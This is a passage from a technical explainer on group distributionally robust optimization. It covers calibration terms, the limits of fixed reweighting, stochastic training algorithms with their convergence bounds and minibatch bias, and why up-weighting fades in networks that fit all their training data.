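$$\min_\theta \ \max_g \ \big\{ L_g(\theta) - c_g \big\}.$$

One choice for $c_g$ is the lowest loss that any model of the same kind can reach on group $g$ alone. The difference $L_g(\theta) - c_g$ is then the regret, the extra loss on the group from sharing a model with the others. In the example, minimizing the worst regret selects model C. A high loss still counts against a model if another model could do much better on that group. If models A and B are the only candidates in the two-group example, the best attainable losses are 0.1 and 0.4. Model A's worst regret is 1.1 and model B's is 0.2, so minimizing the worst regret still selects model B.

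Finding these terms requires a separate training run for each group. Słowik and Bottou mention an alternative for regression by Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann that requires less computation and subtracts the variance of the quantity to predict. With squared loss, the objective then maximizes the smallest amount of variance that the model explains in any group.

Calibration terms can also have the opposite effect. Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ training examples, because training loss tends to fall further below test loss in small groups. At $C = 2$, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.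 On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

### Who sets the calibration terms?

Słowik and Bottou recommend working on each group separately before using DRO. The designer identifies the groups at risk and finds the best performance that the chosen kind of model can reach on each. If a group has little data, they suggest adding the other groups' data at a reduced weight, tuned on validation data from the small group. If the designer finds the results unacceptable, DRO can't help, since its purpose is to come close to them with a single model, and the next step is to find out whether the problem lies in the data or the model. If the results are acceptable, they become the calibration terms. After training, Słowik and Bottou advise a trial deployment in which someone examines the worst cases to find a group missing from the list, adds it, and repeats the procedure.

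The best attainable performance for a group is only an estimate. A model trained on a small group alone may be far from the true optimum, and one that also learns from the other groups may do better. A calibration term based on the weaker model would then be too high and would make the group look better served than it is.

There is also an objection of principle to using regret, which leaves out any loss that cannot be avoided today, even if someone is at fault for it. If a speech recognizer does badly on a dialect because the company collected few recordings of it, the best attainable loss for that dialect is high and its regret can be close to zero, in which case the objective does not favor its speakers. The unadjusted maximum would keep the weight on the dialect, but it may only make the recognizer worse for everyone else without solving the shortage of recordings. Słowik and Bottou warn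 against both outcomes, arguing that the problem in the data needs fixing in either case and that a system which does badly for the majority may end up with no users at all.

With the right terms, calibrated DRO can justify almost any result. If we subtract 0.1 from group 1's loss and 1.5 from group 2's, model A scores 0 in both groups, while model B scores 0.2 in group 1, so the objective selects model A, as ERM does. Słowik and Bottou prove more generally that any local minimum of the average loss over a mixture of the groups is also a local minimum of calibrated DRO when the terms are set to the group losses at that minimum. They conclude that setting the terms amounts to stating which outcomes are acceptable, which depends on the problem and can be highly controversial. Leaving all the terms at zero is also such a decision, because it treats a loss of 1.2 as equally bad in every group,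 whatever its cause.

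## Could training on one fixed reweighting do the same?

*Contextures* (2025) points out that fixed reweighting differs from DRO in keeping the distribution $Q$ the same throughout training. If someone knew the right weights beforehand, DRO might be unnecessary. Suitable weights exist for convex losses under mild conditions, but may not exist for non-convex ones. Even when they exist, they don't always single out the robust model.

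### Convex losses

With convex losses, the game between learner and adversary has an equilibrium $(\theta^*, Q^*)$, and $\theta^*$ also minimizes the ordinary expected loss under $Q^*$. Sagawa and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that every DRO solution has such a $Q^*$ if the loss is also continuous and the set of models and the uncertainty set are convex and compact.

To prove this, write $h(\theta, Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta; Z)$, and let $Q^*$ be the distribution whose lowest attainable expected loss is highest. Then

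$$h(\theta^*, Q^*) \le \max_Q h(\theta^*, Q) = \min_\theta \max_Q h(\theta, Q) = \max_Q \min_\theta h(\theta, Q) = \min_\theta h(\theta, Q^*) \le h(\theta^*, Q^*).$$

The middle equality follows from Sion's theorem, and this is the step that needs convexity. The other steps follow from the definitions of $\theta^*$ and $Q^*$. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal and $\theta^*$ minimizes $h(\theta, Q^*)$.

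Suppose a model predicts a single number $\theta$ for everybody and has squared loss. In group 1 the true value is always 0, and in group 2 it averages 1 with a variance of 0.2. The group losses are

$$L_1 = \theta^2, \qquad L_2 = (1-\theta)^2 + 0.2.$$

Group DRO gives $\theta = 0.6$, where both losses are 0.36. With a weight of $q$ on group 2, the weighted average loss has its minimum at $\theta = q$, so fixed reweighting with 60% on group 2 produces the same model. Because the losses are equal there, every mixture of the groups is a worst case for this model, but only the 40-60 mixture makes the weighted gradients cancel. Guessing equal weights would give $\theta = 0.5$ and a worst-group loss of 0.45.

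Słowik and Bottou show the effect with a linear support vector machine on a population made up of a majority and a minority. ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classified 83% and 82% correctly with the same kind of model. The loss of a support vector machine is convex, so by Proposition 1 the DRO classifier is also a solution of ordinary training on some mixture of the two groups.

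### Several minimizers for the same weights

By Proposition 1, the DRO solution is one of the minimizers under $Q^*$, but other minimizers may not be robust. For example, if we replace the squared loss with the absolute loss and let the true values be exactly 0 and 1, the group losses are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 1. DRO chooses $\theta = 0.5$, with a worst-group loss of 0.5. Here $Q^*$ weights the groups equally, so the average loss is 0.5 for every $\theta$ in this range, and ordinary training on these weights may just as well return $\theta = 0$, which has a loss of 1 on group 2. Any other weights lead to $\theta = 0$ or $\theta = 1$.

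This can't happen if the weighted loss is strictly convex, as in the squared-loss example, because the minimizer is then unique. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* describes a classical case with a unique answer. A forecaster must state probabilities for an outcome, knowing only that the true distribution lies in a certain set, and the loss is the negative log-probability. The worst case is the highest-entropy (least predictable) distribution in the set, and the only robust forecast is that distribution. At the other extreme, a network that can fit every training example can bring the loss close to zero under any weights.

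### Models that no weights can reach

Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with non-convex losses, two equally common data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6. But for any choice of weights, minimizing the weighted average loss gives a model that does well on one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

For example, suppose one model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, another has losses of 1 and 0, and a balanced model has a loss of 0.6 on both. The balanced model's weighted loss is 0.6 whatever the weights are. At least one of the other two always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, because its error falls on the point with the smaller weight. Convex losses would rule this out, because the model halfway between the two extreme ones would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point.

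Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, study the same problem under the name linear scalarization. They ask whether fixed weights on the task losses can reach every Pareto-optimal model, meaning one that no other model can beat on one task without doing worse on another. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that for convex problems, trying all the weights should be enough. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Hu, Xian and colleagues prove that it is generally not enough even for networks with two linear layers. They study networks whose shared layer is too narrow to fit all the tasks, specifically those where it has one unit or one unit fewer than there are tasks. The attainable losses then form several curved surfaces, and a balanced model can lie in a valley where the surfaces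 meet. No fixed weights can reach such a model.

They tested this on data from a robot arm, with three torques to predict and a shared layer of one unit. They trained models with 100,000 random sets of weights, and the models clustered around solutions that favored one or two of the tasks. Two algorithms that adjust the weights during training found balanced models between those clusters. Neither algorithm was DRO, so the experiment is evidence about the limits of fixed weights, not about DRO's performance. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can reach the best loss on every task at once, and any set of positive weights is enough to get there.

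These limits may matter less in large networks. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large-scale comparisons in which fixed weights performed as well as or better than more complex multi-task methods. It names the search for good weights as the main open problem, because existing search methods need multiple training runs.

Choosing at random between models removes the obstacle. In the example with simple numbers, flipping a coin between the two extreme models gives each data point an expected loss of 0.5, below the balanced model's 0.6. Both extreme models minimize the equally weighted loss, so equal weights lead to this random mixture, but training only one of the two models leaves a loss of 1 on one of the points.

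*Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a general method. Each round gives more weight to the losses on which the earlier models did badly, and trains a new model on the weighted average. After $T$ rounds, the method picks one of the models at random. If there are $m$ losses between 0 and 1 and each training run finds the true minimum, the highest expected loss is at most $\sqrt{2\log m / T}$ above the highest loss of the best single model. With ten groups, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 takes about 1,840 training runs, although fewer may be enough in practice.

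If the loss is convex in the model's prediction, as the usual training losses are, averaging the models' predictions gives the same guarantee without randomness. But the result is an ensemble rather than a single model of the original kind. Chen and colleagues prove that finding the best single solution is NP-hard in general, even if the problem can be solved exactly for every fixed set of weights.

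### Local minima and stationary points

A weaker connection holds without convexity. Theorem 1 of Słowik and Bottou states that for a finite number of groups with differentiable losses, every local minimum $\theta^*$ of the DRO problem is a stationary point of the average loss over some mixture of the groups. In other words, there are weights $q_g \ge 0$ that sum to 1, with

$$\sum_g q_g\, \nabla L_g(\theta^*) = 0.$$

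To prove this, let $A$ be the set of all weighted averages of the group gradients at $\theta^*$. Suppose zero is not in $A$, and let $u$ be the point of $A$ closest to zero. Then every $x$ in $A$ satisfies $\langle u, x\rangle \ge \|u\|^2 > 0$, because otherwise moving a little from $u$ toward $x$ would give a point of $A$ closer to zero. The inequality holds for each group's gradient, so a short step of length $t\|u\|$ from $\theta^*$ in the direction $-u$ lowers every group's loss by about $t\|u\|^2$ or more. The highest loss therefore falls too, which contradicts the assumption that $\theta^*$ is a local minimum. So zero must be in $A$, which is the claim. Calibration terms are constants and do not change the gradients, so the theorem also covers calibrated DRO.

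A stationary point need not be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with two losses of a single parameter $w$,

$$L_1 = \tanh(1+w) + \epsilon w^2, \qquad L_2 = \tanh(1-w) + \epsilon w^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Near $w = 0$ the first loss rises with $w$ and the second falls. Their maximum is therefore lowest at $w = 0$, where both are about 0.76. The slopes there are 0.42 and −0.42, so equal weights are the only ones that make $w = 0$ stationary. But both curves bend downward at that point, with a second derivative of about $-0.64 + 2\epsilon$, and so does their average. The DRO minimum is a local maximum of the mixture loss.

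With $\epsilon = 0.01$, ordinary training on equal weights moves away from zero and ends near $w = \pm 2.76$. The average loss there is only 0.10, but one loss is 1.07 and the other is −0.87. Adjusting the weights doesn't help. If training ends on the right, where $L_1$ is the high loss, raising the weight on $L_1$ has little effect until that weight exceeds about 93%. The minimum on the right then disappears, and training jumps to the left, where $L_2$ is the high loss.

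Słowik and Bottou suspect that this rarely happens in overparameterized networks. Along the training path, the loss of such networks tends to be nearly flat in most directions and curve upward in a few. If all the group losses curve upward at the DRO solution, the mixture loss does too, so the stationary point is a local minimum. They add that a definite statement would need more evidence and a formal framework.

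Theorem 3, the converse from the previous section, uses the group losses at a local minimum $\theta^*$ of a mixture loss as calibration terms. These terms make the calibrated objective zero at $\theta^*$. A nearby model could have a lower value only if its loss were lower in every group. Its mixture loss would then be lower too, which is impossible close to a local minimum. In the tanh example, the lopsided solution at $w = 2.76$ therefore solves the calibrated problem with terms of 1.07 and −0.87.

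Theorem 2 extends the first result to infinitely many distributions, such as those produced by altering images in every way too slight to notice. It requires the set of distributions to be tight, which means that for any small $\delta$, one bounded region holds at least $1-\delta$ of the probability under every distribution in the set. Without tightness, a sequence of mixtures can fail to approach any distribution. For example, if the set contains bell curves centered at every point on the real line, mixtures can spread their weight ever more evenly over them, but there is no uniform distribution on the whole line for them to approach. Sets of image distributions are always tight because pixel values have fixed limits.

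### What determines the weights

Sagawa and colleagues point out that even where suitable weights exist, they depend on the DRO solution. Finding them means solving a dual version of the same problem, so reweighting is then no easier than DRO. Common choices, such as weighting each group by the inverse of its size, are guesses at these weights.

The squared-loss example shows how much the weights can vary for the same data and model. Suppose group 2 makes up 10% of the training data.

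| Problem | Weight on group 2 | Prediction $\theta$ | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Chi-square on groups, radius 0.1 | 19% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Chi-square on groups, radius 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| All mixtures | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| All mixtures, calibrated by best attainable loss | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the calibration terms are 0 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 2, because no prediction can remove group 2's variance of 0.2. A term of $c$ on group 2 gives it a weight of $(1.2 - c)/2$, as long as this lies between 0 and 1, so lowering the term by 0.1 raises the weight by five percentage points. Słowik and Bottou describe the same relation for convex losses in general, where reducing a group's calibration term corresponds to increasing its weight.

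The weights also depend on the model. A model that could make a separate prediction for each group would reach the lowest possible loss in both, 0 and 0.2, under any positive weights.

### Is there one unbiased dataset?

In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, an earlier version of their paper, Słowik and Bottou (2021) connect these results to a dispute about what causes unfair predictions. Part of the dispute followed the results of running a photo-upscaling program on pictures of non-white faces. One side holds that better training data would solve such problems, while the other looks for the cause in the algorithm or the whole system. Słowik and Bottou find merit in both positions, provided each is precisely qualified.

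Theorem 1 supports the first side. For a convex problem with a unique solution, someone could run DRO once, record the final weights and publish a dataset with the groups in those proportions. Ordinary training of the same model on that dataset would then give the robust result. But the table contains five such datasets for the same two groups, and the data give no basis for calling any one of them unbiased. Słowik and Bottou conclude that no training set is robust for every purpose. They say the same of DRO, because no single way of setting up the problem guarantees an acceptable result. In their view, DRO moves the difficulty into the choice of distributions and calibration terms.

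Choosing calibration terms instead of mixture weights can still be useful. It is hard to tell from a 60% weight on group 2 how the model will treat anyone, whereas a calibration term is a loss that people can measure and discuss. Słowik and Bottou add that calibration terms may be easier to choose because they have natural reference points, such as equal terms for all groups or the best loss attainable in each. These two choices, shown in the last two rows of the table, differ in whether group 2's unavoidable loss of 0.2 should count against the model, which cannot be decided by reweighting the data.

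This advantage is smaller for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to mislead a model. Theorem 2 implies that a robust image classifier is a stationary point of ordinary training on some distribution of images, but that distribution depends on which alterations the designer counts as invisible. If the designer allows too few, other invisible alterations can still fool the classifier. Allowing too many includes some that are visible enough to change what a person sees, and these can dominate the maximum unless calibration terms allow for them. There are infinitely many possible alterations, so nobody can find the best attainable loss for each one separately. Słowik and Bottou therefore worry that using DRO here may be fundamentally flawed without a reliable measure of what people perceive as the same image.

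## How is the problem solved with stochastic gradients?

The worst-case weights are usually unknown in advance, so training has to find them along with the model. Computing them exactly requires the loss on every training example before each gradient step, which takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch at each step instead, which works for ERM because the batch gradients average to the gradient over the full data. This fails for the worst case because it is a maximum, and maxima computed in small batches do not average to the maximum over the full data. Group DRO avoids this problem by carrying its weights over from one step to the next.

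### The online algorithm for group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues start with equal weights $q_g = 1/m$ on the $m$ groups and repeat four operations:

1. Draw a group $g$, each with probability $1/m$, and then a training example $z$ from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of its loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; z)}$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
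4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; z)$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the adversary updates $q$ and the learner updates $\theta$. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use batches and add momentum to the model's updates. The time per pass over the data differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%, because computing the losses and gradients takes nearly all of that time.

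Model A from the two-group example has losses of 0.1 and 1.5. If we knew both losses exactly, then with equal starting weights and $\eta_q = 0.5$, the two factors would be $e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$ and $e^{0.75} \approx 2.12$, and the renormalized weights would be about 0.33 and 0.67. But the algorithm uses only the loss of the group it draws. If it draws group 2, the weights become about 0.32 and 0.68. If it draws group 1, they become about 0.51 and 0.49, a small move in the wrong direction that later draws of group 2 more than reverse.

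Each weight depends on all the losses observed in that group so far. If the losses stayed at 0.1 and 1.5, ten updates with both losses known would put 99.9% of the weight on group 2. Once training makes the losses equal, the weights stop changing. In the squared-loss example from the previous section, this happens at the prediction $\theta = 0.6$, with weights of 40% and 60%.

An earlier group DRO algorithm, by Oren and colleagues, put all the weight on the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The squared-loss example shows one reason. Just below 0.6, group 2 has the higher loss, and training on it raises the prediction. Just above 0.6, group 1 has the higher loss, and training on it lowers the prediction. With $\eta_\theta = 0.1$, a learner that always trains on the worst group keeps jumping between about 0.48 and 0.68.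 With weights of 40% on group 1 and 60% on group 2, the weighted gradients cancel at 0.6.

Smaller steps would reduce the jumps, and training on the worst group would also converge for convex losses if the group losses were known exactly. But a learner that works from samples has only noisy estimates of them. Suppose the true losses of two groups differ by 0.1, and the losses of single examples vary around them with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Comparing one example from each group picks the wrong group as the worse one 47% of the time. Comparing the summed losses of 1,000 examples from each picks the wrong group only about 1% of the time. Exponential updates use such sums, and a single unusual loss changes the weights only a little if $\eta_q$ is small.

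### How fast it converges for convex losses

The proof treats training as a repeated game. A player's regret is the difference between its total result and the result of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For convex losses, the regret of both players grows only like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. Dividing by $T$ shows that the average of all the models along the way approaches the best possible worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Sagawa and colleagues' bound on the expected gap is

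$$m\,\sqrt{40 \cdot \frac{D^2 G^2 + B^2 \log m}{T}},$$

where $D$, $G$ and $B$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses. With four groups and all three limits equal to 1, a gap of 0.05 takes about 611,000 single-example steps.

The factor $m$ in front comes from uniform sampling. Each group is drawn with probability $1/m$, so an unbiased estimate must multiply the sampled loss by $m$, which makes the estimate noisy. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires on the order of $m^2 \log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

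In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduce this to $m \log m/\varepsilon^2$ by drawing one example from every group at each step. With 64 groups, this takes 64 times fewer examples, ignoring constants. Any method needs at least about $m/\varepsilon^2$ examples. A second version needs only one example per step and treats the choice of group as a bandit problem, in which a player learns the result only of the option it chose. Zhang and colleagues also report gaps in two earlier attempts to prove this rate. Earlier random draws trained the current model, so the losses depend on those draws, and the earlier proofs did not handle this dependence correctly.

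These counts don't include learning the model itself. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) lists bounds that do, for losses between 0 and 1. An early bound was $m(G^2D^2 + \log m)/\varepsilon^2$, and later work reduced it to $(G^2D^2 + m\log m)/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The model's term, $G^2D^2$, is no longer multiplied by the number of groups, $m$, so with ten groups and $G^2D^2 = 100$, the numerator falls from 1,023 to 123.

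All of these results assume that fresh examples are always available. For a fixed dataset, *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) gives an algorithm with complexity of about $m\sqrt{\bar n \log m}/\varepsilon$, where $\bar n$ is the average number of examples per group. Ignoring constants, this improves on the earlier results only if $\varepsilon$ is below $\sqrt{\log m/\bar n}$. For four groups of 1,000 examples, the threshold is about 0.04, close to the sampling error of an average over 1,000 losses. The algorithm therefore mainly helps to minimize the training objective to within less than the sampling error.

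### Why a minibatch understates the worst case

Example-level DRO has one weight for every training example, so a common shortcut is to compute the worst-case weights within each batch. This gives an estimate of the worst-case loss that is too low on average. The five losses from the earlier example (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.0) have a CVaR of 2.2 at 40%. If we draw batches from them at random with replacement, the average CVaR is 1.00 for batches of one, 1.64 for batches of two and 2.06 for batches of five. A batch of one has nothing to reweight, so training on such batches is equivalent to ERM.

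The estimate errs on the low side because the adversary has to stay within the limit in every batch. In a batch without the hard example, it must put its weight on easy ones, although over the full data it could have used that weight elsewhere. (A maximum over group averages computed from a batch errs in the opposite direction, since chance makes some group look worse than it is.)

Levy and colleagues prove upper bounds on this bias. For CVaR, the bound is on the order of $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $B$ is the highest possible loss and $n$ is the batch size. A batch contains on average $\alpha n$ examples from the worst $\alpha$ share of the data, so batches must be larger when $\alpha$ is smaller. For the chi-square penalty with coefficient $\tau$, the bound shrinks faster, like $B^2/(\tau n)$. For a chi-square ball, it shrinks like $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log n/n}$. If the distribution of losses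 has no large gaps, the bias falls like $1/n$ in all three cases.

The variance of the gradient estimate also falls like $1/n$ for CVaR and the chi-square penalty. For the chi-square ball, the variance in some problems stays on the order of $\rho$ at any batch size. Levy and colleagues therefore solve the ball-constrained problem by minimizing the penalized objective plus $\tau\rho$ over both the model and $\tau$, searching one range of $\tau$ at a time.

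Varying the batch size at random can also produce a gradient estimator with almost no bias. Most steps use a small batch. Occasionally the algorithm draws a large one, computes the difference between the gradient on the whole batch and the average of the gradients on its two halves, and scales up this correction to compensate for how rarely large batches are drawn. The estimator reproduces the average gradient of very large batches, but its expected batch size grows only with the logarithm of their size.

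The table compares the number of gradient evaluations needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for convex losses on $N$ training examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. ERM needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations.

| Method | CVaR | Chi-square penalty | Chi-square ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data at every step | $N/\varepsilon^2$ | $N/\varepsilon^2$ | $N/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Stochastic gradients on the dual | $1/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/(\tau^2\varepsilon^2)$ | no bound |
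| Levy and colleagues | $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/(\tau\varepsilon^2)$ | $\rho/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Lower bound for any method | $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/(\tau\varepsilon^2)$ | $\rho/\varepsilon^2$ |

For CVaR and the penalty, their method is as fast as possible. Whether the ball can be solved faster remained an open question.

The plain batch method did better in experiments than the theory suggests. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and a set of 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. This table shows the time and the number of passes over the data needed to get within 2% of the best training objective with the chi-square penalty.

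| Batch size | ImageNet, minutes | ImageNet, passes | Digits, minutes | Digits, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 850 | 7 | not reached | not reached |
| 50 | 116 | 5 | 24 | 107 |
| 500 | 29 | 5 | 5.8 | 104 |
| 5,000 | 16.5 | 5 | 4.4 | 131 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| All data | 380 | 180 | 37 | 1,680 |

For nearly all objectives, the error from bias was small at any batch size above 10. The batch objective was as biased as predicted, but minimizing it gave almost the same model as minimizing the full objective. The estimator with random batch sizes was too noisy to reach the 2% mark on either dataset.

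Compared with ERM, DRO lowered the loss of the worst subgroup of digits by 17.5% to 27%, but accuracy improved only slightly. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, loss fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy rose by about four percentage points, while accuracy over all classes dropped by about one point. Levy and colleagues conclude that DRO mainly helps when the loss itself matters, which fits Hu and colleagues' result on the worst-case error rate.

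### Dual objectives and adaptive samplers

The dual form of CVaR, in which the learner minimizes over the model and the cutoff together, avoids the bias. Its objective is an ordinary average, so batches give unbiased gradients. But only examples above the cutoff contribute to the model's gradient, each scaled up by $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a batch of 128 contains 1.3 such examples on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) notes that outside machine learning, too, the variance of the gradient typically grows as the tail gets smaller, so methods that control the variance have to increase their sample sizes faster.

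*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) reduces this noise by drawing hard examples more often. The sampler picks example $i$ with probability $q_i$, and the learner takes an ordinary gradient step on it. Because the step is unscaled, the gradients are no larger than in ERM. The sampler then multiplies the example's score by $e^{\eta_q \ell_i/q_i}$, where dividing by $q_i$ compensates for how few updates rarely drawn examples get. Finally, it converts the scores into probabilities of at most $1/(\alpha N)$, the maximum that CVaR allows.

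In a test with neural networks, this adaptive sampler reached 85% training accuracy in 7 passes over the data, compared with 9 for ERM and 21 for a smoothed version of the dual. The dual itself never got past 70%. On simple classification tasks, the dual did reach a low CVaR, but it did so by predicting nearly equal probabilities for all classes, which avoids very high losses but makes the predictions of little use. The adaptive sampler had a lower CVaR than ERM and about the same accuracy.

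The theory for this sampler is less favorable. Curi and colleagues bound the gap by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{N\log N/T}$. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 with 50,000 examples would take about 1,100 passes over the data, far more than their experiments used.

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren, 2020) uses a simpler sampler for the KL penalty. The sampler stores the most recent loss of every training example and draws batches using exponential KL weights computed from the stored losses. After each step, it updates the stored losses of the examples it drew. The other stored losses go out of date, so when an example is drawn, an optional correction multiplies its gradient by $e^{(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})/\tau}$. The method limits this factor to a fixed range to keep training stable.

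The main test was segmenting brain tumors in MRI scans. The extra work took about 0.006% of the time for a training step, and the stored losses for 268 scans took up 2,144 bytes. The Dice score measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions on a scale up to 100. In 125 test cases, the range of the middle half of the scores narrowed from 15.6 to 13.8 points for one part of the tumor and from 14.3 to 12.5 for another. For the whole tumor, it widened slightly, from 5.4 to 5.9.

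These results are for a temperature of 0.01, at which an example with a stored loss 0.1 below another's is about 22,000 times less likely to be drawn. If that example's actual loss rises, its stored loss may stay out of date for a long time. Fidon and colleagues prove that an example's chance of selection never falls when the other examples' losses fall, so neglected examples are eventually drawn again. At a temperature of 0.001, the mean and median scores were lower than with ERM.

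### Step sizes, small groups and model selection

In group DRO, a larger step size $\eta_q$ changes the group weights faster but makes them more sensitive to noise. Suppose two groups have equal weights and the algorithm draws a mislabeled example with a loss of 8. At $\eta_q = 0.5$, that draw raises its group's weight from 50% to 98%. At $\eta_q = 0.01$, the weight rises only to 52%. But at this smaller step size, raising group 2's weight from 50% to 90% for model A takes 157 updates, even when both losses are known. Larger batches make the group losses less noisy and so allow larger steps.

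How batches are sampled matters most for very small groups. If batches of 128 are drawn from the whole Waterbirds training set, about 22% of them contain none of the 56 images of waterbirds on land. Drawing the groups with equal probability solves this problem, but each of the 56 images then appears about 21 times in as many draws as there are training images, so the network can memorize them more easily.

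Zhang and colleagues consider the case where each group has a limited number of examples. They scale the group losses in the objective so that groups with more data can converge faster. Drawing from each group in proportion to its size leaves an error of order $\sqrt{n_1 \log m}/n_g$ in group $g$, where $n_1$ is the size of the largest group. For a group of 56 examples when the largest has 3,500, this is about eight times the error from training on the 56 alone, ignoring the logarithmic factor. Their alternative takes a fixed number of steps and draws larger batches from larger groups. Its error for the small group is close to that from training on that group alone.

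Zhang and colleagues minimize the average loss of the $k$ worst groups. This limits each group's weight to $1/k$, so that a single group with very noisy labels can't take all the weight.

The convergence bounds apply to the average of all models during training, but practitioners usually keep one saved version. Sagawa and colleagues chose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, so that data needed group labels too. They made the Waterbirds validation set more balanced than the training set and warn that selection would be noisier without this balancing. If a validation group has 50 examples and the model gets 90% of them right, the standard error is about four points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods. For chi-square sets, Levy and colleagues recommend tuning the penalty $\tau$ on validation data, because the right radius is usually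 unknown.

### What remains for non-convex models

The convergence proofs assume convexity, so they don't cover neural networks. Averaging the parameters of many networks may not produce a good network, and gradient steps may not find the minimum of a weighted loss even when the weights are fixed. Levy and colleagues' bounds on bias and variance still hold, because they concern the losses and gradients of a given model. A batch therefore still gives a reasonable estimate of the worst case, but training is not guaranteed to reach a good model.

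Curi and colleagues obtain a guarantee for networks by assuming a procedure that can minimize any weighted average loss to within a known error, which adds to the gap. This minimization is NP-hard in general, so the guarantee depends on stochastic gradient descent coming close to the minimum in practice. Fidon and colleagues don't need this assumption. They prove that for sufficiently wide networks and small learning rates, their sampler without the optional correction reaches a point where the gradient of the DRO objective is almost zero, even though the sampler uses outdated losses.

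Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, point out that general methods for non-convex minimax problems guarantee only such stationary points. This is too weak to ensure that even a single neuron learns well, with or without distribution shift. They prove a stronger result for one neuron with squared loss, known groups and arbitrary errors in the labels. If $w^*$ is the best neuron for the DRO objective and $\mathrm{OPT}$ is its worst-group loss, their algorithm finds a $\hat w$ with

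$$\|\hat w - w^*\|^2 \le C \cdot \mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is a constant greater than 1 that does not depend on the number of groups or inputs. The loss of $\hat w$, under the mixture of groups that is worst for $w^*$, is then also at most a constant times $\mathrm{OPT}$, plus $\varepsilon$. The result is most useful when some neuron fits every group well. If even the best one has a high loss in some group, $\hat w$ may be several times worse. In this setting, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can bring the factor on the loss down to 1, even for a single group.

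The proof assumes that inputs rarely take extreme values and vary enough in every direction within each group. Under these conditions, the algorithm needs about as many examples as the best methods for convex group DRO. It applies a form of momentum to the group weights instead of the model's parameters, which saves memory because there are far fewer groups than parameters. The guarantee does not cover networks with several layers.

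## Why does up-weighting fade in networks that fit all their training data?

Weights on the training examples matter when lowering the loss on some examples raises it on others. An overparameterized model has enough capacity to fit every training example, so this trade-off doesn't arise. If training continues until all the losses are close to zero, group DRO can end up with nearly the same classifier as ERM. Between 2014 and 2022, researchers worked out why this happens and found that strong regularization, early stopping or a different loss function can preserve the effect of the weights.

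### Zero loss under every weighting

If the loss cannot be negative and a model has zero loss on every training example, then its average loss, its weighted average loss under any weights, and its loss in every group are all zero. No model can do better on any of these measures, so this model solves ERM, every fixed reweighting, and group DRO. Junfeng Wen, Chun-Nam Yu and Russell Greiner described this in 2014 for convex losses.

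The negative log-probability never quite reaches zero, but a small average training loss still limits the loss of every group. If the average is $\epsilon$, a group with a share $p_g$ of the data has an average loss of at most $\epsilon/p_g$. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so if the average loss over all images is 0.0001, the average over these 56 is at most 0.0086. At that loss, the model gives the correct label a probability of about 99%.

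A perfect fit to the training set is weak evidence of how a network will perform on new data. An overparameterized network can fit the same data in many ways, and these solutions may classify a new waterbird on land very differently. The training objective barely distinguishes between them, so the solution that training reaches depends on where gradient descent starts and which solution it tends toward. This tendency is called the implicit bias of gradient descent.

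### The maximum-margin classifier

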